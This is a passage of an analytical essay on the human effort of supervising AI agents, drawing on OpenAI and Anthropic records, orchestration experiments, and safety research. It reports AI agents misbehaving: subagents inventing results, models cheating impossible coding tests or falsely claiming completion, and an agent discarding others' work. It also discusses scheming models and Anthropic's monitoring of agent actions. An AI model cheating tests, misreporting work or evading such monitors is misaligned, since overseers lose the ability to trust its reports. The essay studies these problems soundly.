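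Agents were better at checking plain facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had instructions to check its subordinates' work, caught all five. A lead agent may therefore be able to check for false numbers in place of a human supervisor, who would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth running.

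Two cases show that an agent can do all the engineering for a research project and still produce a paper that experts reject, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a different model and agent software, and saw similar failures, though they didn't have the experts grade that paper. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

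The two cases also can't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same, and it would be useless for deciding which of fifty results deserve a person's attention.

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because this grading takes experts days. If an expert needs two days to review six days of an agent's work, the fan-out formula gives (6 + 2) / 2, or 4 agents per expert. The study's reviewers knew the question thoroughly. A supervisor who gives agents a question to avoid spending months on it won't know it as well, and will either need longer to review the work or miss more.

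### Errors that experts would miss

Human experts did at least find the faults in those two papers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss errors that experts would miss. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective ("scheming"). They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

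Bowkis and colleagues begin by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. The authors worry about those where human judgement is systematically flawed. If people all tend to make the same mistake, adding reviewers or giving them more time may not reveal it.

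Safety research has at least two important tasks of this kind. The first is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour in the real world. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as tests of honesty, and someone has to judge how much these reveal.

The second is combining the evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a test that the next model has passed, and a scheming model would have a 20% chance of passing any one of them. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in ten million times. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and a scheming model would pass every test if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, a scheming model has at least a 5% chance of passing all ten. Someone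 who treated the tests as independent would then be far too confident that the model isn't scheming, even if every paper were correct about its own test.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors would be harder to find than those of human researchers, who also share assumptions. Developers train models partly to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Agents may produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry, and more advanced systems may use arguments that nobody can follow.

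Current models produce some misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are relatively easy to catch. They make it more plausible that models will produce misleading research on harder tasks, but they don't show how often that research would get past expert reviewers.

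### How much checking research needs

The best reply to this argument is that a research programme can tolerate many undetected errors if later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this has usually happened in science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. A laboratory trying to make a model more capable gets similar corrections much sooner, because it can train the model and measure the result.

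Checking every result can take more time than it saves when each error wastes little time. Suppose one result in twenty is wrong, and each wrong result wastes ten hours of researchers' time before somebody discovers it. Reviewing a hundred results for an hour each takes 100 hours and saves at most 50. If each wrong result would waste 1,000 hours, the same reviews could save up to 5,000. A laboratory could therefore let agents use minor findings unchecked and have its experts check only the findings that much other work depends on.

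People may also need less time to check research than to do it, as Wen and colleagues reported, though a numerical score had already shown which of their agents' methods performed well. AI reviewers can help too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its related journals, and judged that 81.8% of the criticisms made only by AI reviewers were correct.

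However, AI reviewers resembled each other more than human reviewers did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human would. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of participants in a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

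Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving people less to check. An agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain what the agent had learned. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test how much they preserved. Human reviewers could then examine this small number of papers thoroughly. This would shorten the queue, but the new studies could preserve mistaken conclusions as faithfully as correct ones.

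The reply is weakest for the decision that Bowkis and colleagues care about most, which is whether a model is safe to release. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that it is, the model may do serious harm before anyone corrects the error. The laboratory might therefore have to find the error before release, however many hours of expert attention this took.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how such an error could arise, but they don't estimate how common it would be. One of the experiments they propose could help estimate this. A team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of other agents. If the experimenters also varied how long the second team had to search, they could measure how many errors remain after a given amount of human review.

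## What do AI laboratories' own records show about where the burden falls?

OpenAI and Anthropic use thousands of agents in their own research and engineering, and in 2026 both companies published records of how their staff work with these agents. Unlike the experiments on agent teams, these records cover real projects that last for weeks. But the companies mostly counted what the agents did, so the effort of the people managing them has to be inferred from figures collected for other purposes.

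### Three agent-workdays for every human workday

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of agent running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent running time had been less than total human labour.

A researcher could reach 24.8 hours by keeping about three agents busy throughout the working day, or one busy day and night. Both seem manageable, since most of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues ran two to four agents at once. But 24.8 hours is an average, and use varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By comparison, the software company that He and colleagues studied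 spent $856 per developer in a month.

Suppose nine researchers each keep one agent running all day and a tenth keeps 22 running. The average is 3.1 agents per person, but nine of the ten have little to manage. The tenth could give each agent only 22 minutes of attention a day, even with no other work.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much work the agents do. If a new model did the same tasks twice as fast, the figure would fall to about 1.6 unless researchers gave the agents more to do. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an agent counts as running while it waits for an experiment to finish. It counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

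OpenAI also reports that more researchers are running four or more agents at once. This count uses each researcher's peak for the day and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A researcher who gives one instruction to one agent would count if that agent briefly started three others. The count does not measure fan-out, because a researcher may never look at most of the agents included in it.

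### Planning and interventions

OpenAI sorted the tokens the agents produced by activity, using a classification from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development. The classification divides AI research and development into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of activity in August than in January. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring experiments grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

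This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But counting tokens exaggerates the difference between planning and coding. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the code for that project may run to 10,000 lines. Agents could therefore influence many decisions while producing little planning text. The count also leaves out the planning that people do, so it can't show whether a researcher spends ten minutes or two days a week on it.

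OpenAI's figures on interventions come closer to measuring human effort. An AI classifier grouped tasks by how long a person would have needed and judged, where it could, whether the agents had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI does not define "intervention". It presents the figure as evidence that agents still need "significant human steering", so the term presumably covers messages that correct or redirect an agent after it has started. It is unclear whether the term also covers answering an agent's question or approving a command. The figure also does not distinguish a task with one intervention from a task with ten.

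The human time required could therefore vary widely. On a task that would take a person six hours, a researcher who makes one two-minute correction saves nearly all of that time, while one who makes four 45-minute corrections saves only half. The figure also covers only successful tasks, though people spend time on failed ones too. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may include much of the open-ended research.

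Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, counts a session with the company's coding agent as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without requiring corrections. If a researcher corrects an agent once and the agent then finishes the job, Anthropic would not record a success, whereas OpenAI would record a success with an intervention.

In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks by Anthropic's stricter definition, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate copy of Claude judged the sessions. If its judgements are right, the share that failed or needed correction fell from about 74% to 24%. That would greatly reduce the attention each session needs, but people may respond by starting more sessions. Someone who went from 10 a week to 31 would still have about seven that failed or needed correction.

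### Help that colleagues used to give

The agents have taken over some coordination that people used to do with each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere instead.

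This is one of the clearest savings of human time in either company's records, because it frees both the experts who used to answer the questions and the researchers who had to wait for answers. It probably has a drawback too. One Anthropic employee said that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude does not. Such small exchanges are one way people learn what their colleagues are working on, so researchers who ask each other for less help may need another way to notice when two of them are solving the same problem.

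### Eight times as much code to review

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. But quantity matters to reviewers. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed.

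Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. It does not report how long changes wait or how many hours people spend on reviews. It also names a bottleneck outside engineering, which is that employees working with the models have produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and cheaper experiments don't make that choice easier.

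To relieve human reviewers, Anthropic has Claude automatically review every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested this automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached production.

These were all bugs that Anthropic's earlier checks had missed, so catching a third of them would be an improvement if people went on reviewing as before. The test is much weaker evidence about whether Claude could replace those people, because it left out the bugs they had caught. Suppose human reviewers catch 90 of every 100 bugs and the automated reviewer catches a third of the other 10. Together they catch about 93. The automated reviewer alone might catch 90 or 40, and either would be consistent with the test. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, each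 of which would take up engineers' time.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

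The gap between an eightfold increase in merged code and a fourfold increase in self-reported productivity doesn't measure how much engineers lose to management. The two figures cover different groups of people, and a line of code isn't a fixed amount of output. The survey question, as Anthropic describes it, also didn't ask how people spent their time.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much time oversight took in its most striking example. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Overseeing it in either a day or a month would be an excellent result, but an engineer could oversee about twenty such projects a month if each took a day, and only one if each took a month.

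Supervisors also have to keep track of what their agents are doing. Another employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The ParallelPilot user who felt that the dashboard had replaced a mental picture of the work had a similar complaint. The employee's remark is only one person's account, but the burden it describes would not show up in the amount of code merged.

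### Choosing the next step

If people spend more of their time choosing what agents should do, the burden will depend on how many of those choices agents can make themselves. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability using records of sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

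The company found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed each model only what had happened before the detour and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, chose the better step 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

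Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better, so the test favoured the models. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

A supervisor doesn't know in advance whether a researcher is about to choose well or badly. Suppose a model's suggestion is better 64% of the time when the researcher is about to choose badly and 20% of the time when the researcher is about to choose well. The model's suggestion will be better more than half the time overall only if the researcher is about to choose badly in more than two-thirds of cases. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers, so these results favour using Claude for second opinions over letting it decide. The researcher then has to read and weigh each second opinion, which takes more attention.

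The test also concerned small decisions within a session. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. These decisions are part of directing and checking, the coordination tasks that are hardest to score automatically.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The company built a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the levels that matter most for the results:

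| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at level AL5.

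The difference between the two figures shows that at least 64% of the work at Anthropic in August was at AL3, where a person directs the AI closely. This was still the most common arrangement, although the rise to 26% attracted the headlines.

When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, its supervisor no longer has to direct each part, but must still write a good prompt at the start and judge the result at the end. The index doesn't measure how long either takes. Work could count as AL4 whether the supervisor reads the agent's whole analysis or only glances at the summary. The total amount of work may also have grown between February and August, in which case people might be spending as many hours on directing as before, spread over more tasks.

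Anthropic determined the levels by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The choice of records could also bias the result, because an agent's work leaves a long written trail, while a researcher may think about a problem for an afternoon and write only "try the smaller model first". A rater who sees only the records may give the agent too much credit for the work that followed.

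### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. If each needed ten minutes of a person's attention in an eight-hour day, supervising them would take 5,000 hours a day, the full working time of 625 people. Most of these agents probably receive much less attention. Anthropic says in its June report that its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents, so people may see only the results that a lead agent passes on.

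The company says an automated monitor screens every action for harmful behaviour before an agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviews records of the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

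According to Business Today, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 50, or one in every one or two million. Even if each case took two hours to investigate, three people could handle them all. The resources Anthropic uses for this kind of checking are almost entirely compute.

Such monitoring can scale to 30,000 agents because it checks only for dangerous or unauthorized actions. It wouldn't flag a pointless experiment that was run safely and with authorization. Judging whether an experiment was worth running and whether its result is correct is a separate job, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures for how many of those decisions reach a person.

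### Thirty thousand changes a day

Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company gave these figures in October in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, an engineering account of why it had stopped using Git, the standard system for tracking changes to a program.

Git gives each user a full copy of a project and its history so people can work offline. At Anthropic, nearly all the users had become agents and automated jobs that were always online, and the history of the main version alone took up almost 100 gigabytes. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the company as saying its automated tests fetched the code about 25 million times a day. At the peak, Anthropic ran several hundred internal copies of the Git server to handle the load.

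Anthropic replaced Git with its own system, Scion, which sends each agent only the files it needs. It also built a code-review tool, Antique, and about half a dozen related systems. Seven people did all this in five months, with Claude writing the code. Second Thoughts compares this with a similar Google project that took a larger team over four years, though Google's was harder in some respects.

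Scion reduced the compute Anthropic uses for integration. It needs a two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the old Git servers, and fetching code for tests and research jobs takes seconds instead of minutes.

The seven engineers designed the system and weighed its trade-offs themselves. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026), reports that they often had to stop Claude when it broke one of the system's core constraints or built something needlessly complicated. This is close to what Brooks wanted, with a few people designing and many workers building. The engineers also knew what a source-control system should do and could test whether theirs did it, an advantage that researchers often lack.

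It is much less clear who reviewed the 30,000 changes. If a person spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working time of more than 300 people. In May, the same five minutes per change would have occupied 26. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the changes a person read, but three parts of its process suggest how it manages:

- The automated Claude reviewer reads each change before it merges, according to Anthropic's June report.
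- The engineers who built Scion review what each change is meant to do, and no longer go through it line by line.
- With thousands of changes merging in parallel, the company relies heavily on automated tests that run after merging and before release. When changes conflict, Claude fixes the conflict.

Only the second involves people, and it describes a team of seven. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に* (2026) likewise reports that the team still reviews Claude's changes but spends more of its time on their purpose than on reading code. Checking a change's purpose is quicker than reading its code, but an engineer who checks only the purpose has to trust the tests to show that the code fulfils it. Anthropic's merges rose twelvefold in four months, and at the company He and colleagues studied, a threefold rise in pull requests was enough to leave many more of them without human review.

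Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, now lands 65% of that team's pull requests for product engineering. This figure doesn't show whether anyone read those pull requests closely before they merged, so it doesn't settle where the burden falls.

In June, Anthropic named human review as a bottleneck. In October, it said the bottleneck was infrastructure built for the pace of human developers, such as source control and automated testing. In between, the company may have largely solved its review problem by giving more of the work to Claude and asking people to check less of each change. But the October account comes from infrastructure engineers, who would naturally notice the limits of infrastructure first. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) predicts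 that faster source control will move the bottleneck to testing, security review and deployment. GitLab has an interest in making this prediction because it sells tools for those stages, though the argument follows the logic of Amdahl's law.

### How far the records can be trusted

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the agents whose usefulness they report, so the figures that make agents look productive should be treated with caution. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business in which it argues that customers will find more work worth paying for as models improve. The less flattering figures, such as the interventions in over half of OpenAI's longer successful tasks and the 20% result in Anthropic's second test of research decisions, deserve more confidence because neither company had a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

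Outsiders have started to check some of these claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. More openness would therefore help but wouldn't settle how much the agents speed up research.

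METR and Anthropic also drew different conclusions from some of the same information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two companies' figures can't be combined into one estimate. OpenAI measures agents' running time per human workday, while Anthropic gives the number of agents running at once and the share of work that Claude leads. Running time could triple without changing the share Claude leads if researchers gave agents more tasks of the same kind. Neither company publishes how many hours its researchers spend writing prompts, reading results or choosing between them. Lee (2026) points out in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just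 Exposed* that a rise in merged changes doesn't show how much human effort went into merging them. Lee's company is building a product to measure this, but the observation is correct.

The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays does not show how much time researchers spend managing agents. Suppose two laboratories both report 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. In one, researchers spend an hour a day managing their agents and the rest thinking about new ideas. In the other, they spend six hours a day correcting agents and reading their reports. The first laboratory could probably add more agents right away, but the second could not. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would distinguish the two.

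## How much of the manager's work can orchestration take over?

Researchers who spend six hours a day correcting agents and reading their reports could hand some of that work to other agents. Since June 2025, several developers have described systems that do this. In one project, one engineer supervised 64 agents at a time, while most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four. These descriptions come from people who built or used the systems, mostly at Anthropic and Cursor, which both sell coding agents. But they also describe failures and are unusually specific about what people still had to do.

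### Planners that split a goal

Anthropic's research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents, was an early commercial system in which one agent directed others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how a lead agent makes a plan, starts several subagents and gives each part of the question. Each subagent searches in its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and sends back only what seems useful. The lead agent then combines the findings or orders more searches. On Anthropic's own test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

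Anthropic's lead agents could take over assigning tasks only after people had written down how to do it well. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. After one vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Engineers watched the agents work step by step and then wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt. The rules called for one agent to find a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They also required each assignment to include an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries.

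The system saves people's time by using more compute. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many. Anthropic thinks teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. On a search benchmark, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent using the same number of tokens.

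Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried to do without a lead agent. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal status that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

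A month later, Lin described two more failed Cursor designs in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In the first, one agent planned everything in advance and another led the workers. The project moved at the pace of the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the next cycle. In the second, a single agent did all the planning and supervision. It had about ten jobs to do at once, and it began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early.

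In the design that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part in the same way. Each worker carries out one task without contacting other workers, then sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings. A single lead with 100 workers would have to deal with all of them, but a root planner with ten subplanners, each with ten workers, can direct the same number through 110 links, and no agent deals with more than 11 others.

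Hundreds of agents organized in this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Nobody at Cursor had to intervene while they worked, but people rewrote the instructions as the project developed. When the instructions were just to implement the web's technical specifications, the agents worked on obscure features. Lin also blames the instructions for an early version whose architecture could not grow into a full browser. The agents were supposed to write the browser from scratch, but they used existing libraries until later instructions listed which ones to avoid.

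Planning can be fairly cheap. Later in 2026, Cursor had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* gives the cost for different combinations of models. In this table, the planners' cost is the total minus the workers' cost.

| Planner and worker models | Total cost | Workers | Planners | Planners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
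| GPT-5.5 for both | $10,565 | $9,373 | $1,192 | 11% |
| Opus 4.8 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $1,339 | $411 | $928 | 69% |

Planning cost roughly $1,000 in both runs, so its share of the total depended mostly on what the workers cost. The choice of planner can also affect the workers' cost. When Cursor used Fable 5 as the planner instead of Opus 4.8, the planner cost slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost substantially more.

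### Claiming tasks

Locks can prevent repeated work if they don't make every agent wait for the same file. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler without a lead agent. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. Carlini's locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each one covered only one task.

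However, claims are useful only if there are enough separate tasks for every agent. While the compiler was failing many different tests, each agent could pick a different one. Later the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, and this was effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, a compiler known to work. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it didn't, the agent could compile some of them with GCC instead and test again. If one file in a selection of 64 triggers a bug, an agent can find it in six tests by halving the group each time. Agents with different selections found different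 bugs, so they no longer all worked on the same one. After that, they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

The comparison with GCC let the agents work largely in parallel on a task they had previously had to do in sequence. They could claim tasks from a list without Carlini's help, but when only one task was left, he had to devise this new way to split the work himself.

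Agents with different tasks can also write the same code twice. Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and combining duplicates. The problem was worse at Cursor, where planners that didn't know about each other could build the same component. In one attempt at SQLite, Cursor's older system produced 54 packages of code, including three for SQL. The newer system produced nine packages with the same model. Lin says Cursor's planners have to make the design decisions themselves before they delegate, and must not leave the same decision to be made in two branches of the plan.

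Both developers also had their agents keep notes, much like the shared forums that research agents use. Each of Carlini's sessions began with no memory of earlier ones, so agents spent considerable time finding out where the project stood. Over two weeks they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written. Cursor's newer agents maintain a shared guide, and every agent reads its index when it starts. The guide has a length limit, which keeps this initial reading from growing indefinitely.

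A job that already consists of separate pieces is easier to divide. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, so the software could assign files to agents without a planner to think of tasks. Sumner, who created Bun and has worked at Anthropic since it bought the project, used about 50 workflows, each a repeated cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting, with up to 64 agents at a time. After 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests and he merged it. The work cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

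### Merging the results

Carlini's agents merged their own changes. Conflicts were frequent, but he found that the agents could resolve them. Cursor first tried an integrator, an agent that checked all the workers' changes and resolved conflicts between them. With hundreds of workers sending it changes, the integrator soon became a bottleneck, as a human reviewer can. Cursor removed it and let the workers merge their own code.

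In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts. By the time of the SQLite experiment he had changed his mind, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor therefore added a neutral agent that steps in when changes conflict. Planners also record their decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any contradictions. If too many agents are changing one large file, a worker can flag it, and the system then blocks new changes to the file until another agent has split it up.

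Cursor tested the older and newer systems on SQLite with the same models and the same time budget. The results with the model Grok 4.5 differed most in how the agents' changes fitted together:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Stopped before two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |

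The older system saved changes about 70 times as fast as the newer one, but much of this activity was agents interfering with each other's work. After four hours, the newer system answered 80% of the test queries correctly. Across the four combinations of models tested, the newer system scored 73% to 85% at that point, and the older one scored 11% to 77%.

The models were the same, so better orchestration probably explains most of the improvement. Cursor changed many parts of the system at once, which makes it impossible to say how much the merging agent contributed. But with so few conflicts, the merging agent would have had little to do, which suggests that the improvement came largely from dividing the work so that fewer conflicts arose.

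Sumner's agents interfered with each other in a way that no merging agent could easily have fixed. About two minutes after he started the full translation, one agent ran a Git command that set aside unfinished changes, and another ran one that discarded them. The agents shared a folder, so these commands affected all of the agents' work. Sumner didn't have enough disk space to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he had the workflow forbid such commands and divided the agents among four copies.

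Merging can also stall if the standard is too strict. When Cursor required the code to be completely correct before every saved change, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin reports that it was faster to accept a small, steady number of errors and plan to clean them up before release. A research group would take a greater risk by doing this, since a mistaken finding is harder to notice than a typo.

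### Tests and reviewer agents

Automatic tests are an attractive replacement for human checking because rerunning them takes processor time but little human attention. Writing them can take much more attention. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, since agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he built stricter tests.

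The finished compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build Linux for three kinds of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 agent sessions and cost just under $20,000. But the programs it compiled were less efficient than those from GCC with all optimizations off, and the compiler had to call GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but wasn't fully successful, because fixes kept breaking other features.

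For Bun, Sumner used reviewer agents as well as tests. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code that had compiled without errors would release a block of memory while another component still needed it.

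This arrangement uses a lot of compute. If all four roles were active at once, 32 of the 64 agents were reviewing and only 16 were writing new code. Sumner doesn't say what share of the $165,000 went to review. Lin says review costs much less than the work it checks, but gives no figure either.

Bun's tests made more than a million individual checks, and Sumner made sure they had run. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which his team later fixed. One involved a kind of safety check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the released program. In Bun, that check also did necessary work, which the released version therefore skipped. The Zig and Rust code looked almost identical, and the test version worked correctly.

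Extra reviewers help most when they tend to miss different faults, so Cursor tried giving them different information and running them on different models. Lin believes combining the reviewers contributed greatly to the quality of the code, but different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit.

Anthropic could not test its research system in the same way, because a report rarely has a single correct version. Instead, another model scored the reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and quality of sources. People who tried the system still noticed that its agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search results over better sources such as academic papers, so Anthropic added guidance about sources to the agents' prompts.

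### What the people still did

In each of these projects, people spent less time on individual pieces of work and more on the system that produced them:

| Project | Standard for judging the result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | A list of criteria that a model applied | Wrote the rules for delegating, studied failures and tried out the system |
| Cursor's browser | Technical specifications for the web | Redesigned the orchestration, studied the agents' logs and rewrote the instructions |
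| Cursor's version of SQLite | The manual, and a test suite hidden from the agents | Chose the task and models, then reviewed the code and looked for cheating |
| C compiler | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Set the goal and parts of the design, wrote tests, divided the kernel work and gave some agents special roles |
| Bun in Rust | The original program and its tests | Chose the method of translation, monitored the workflows, read code and decided when to merge |

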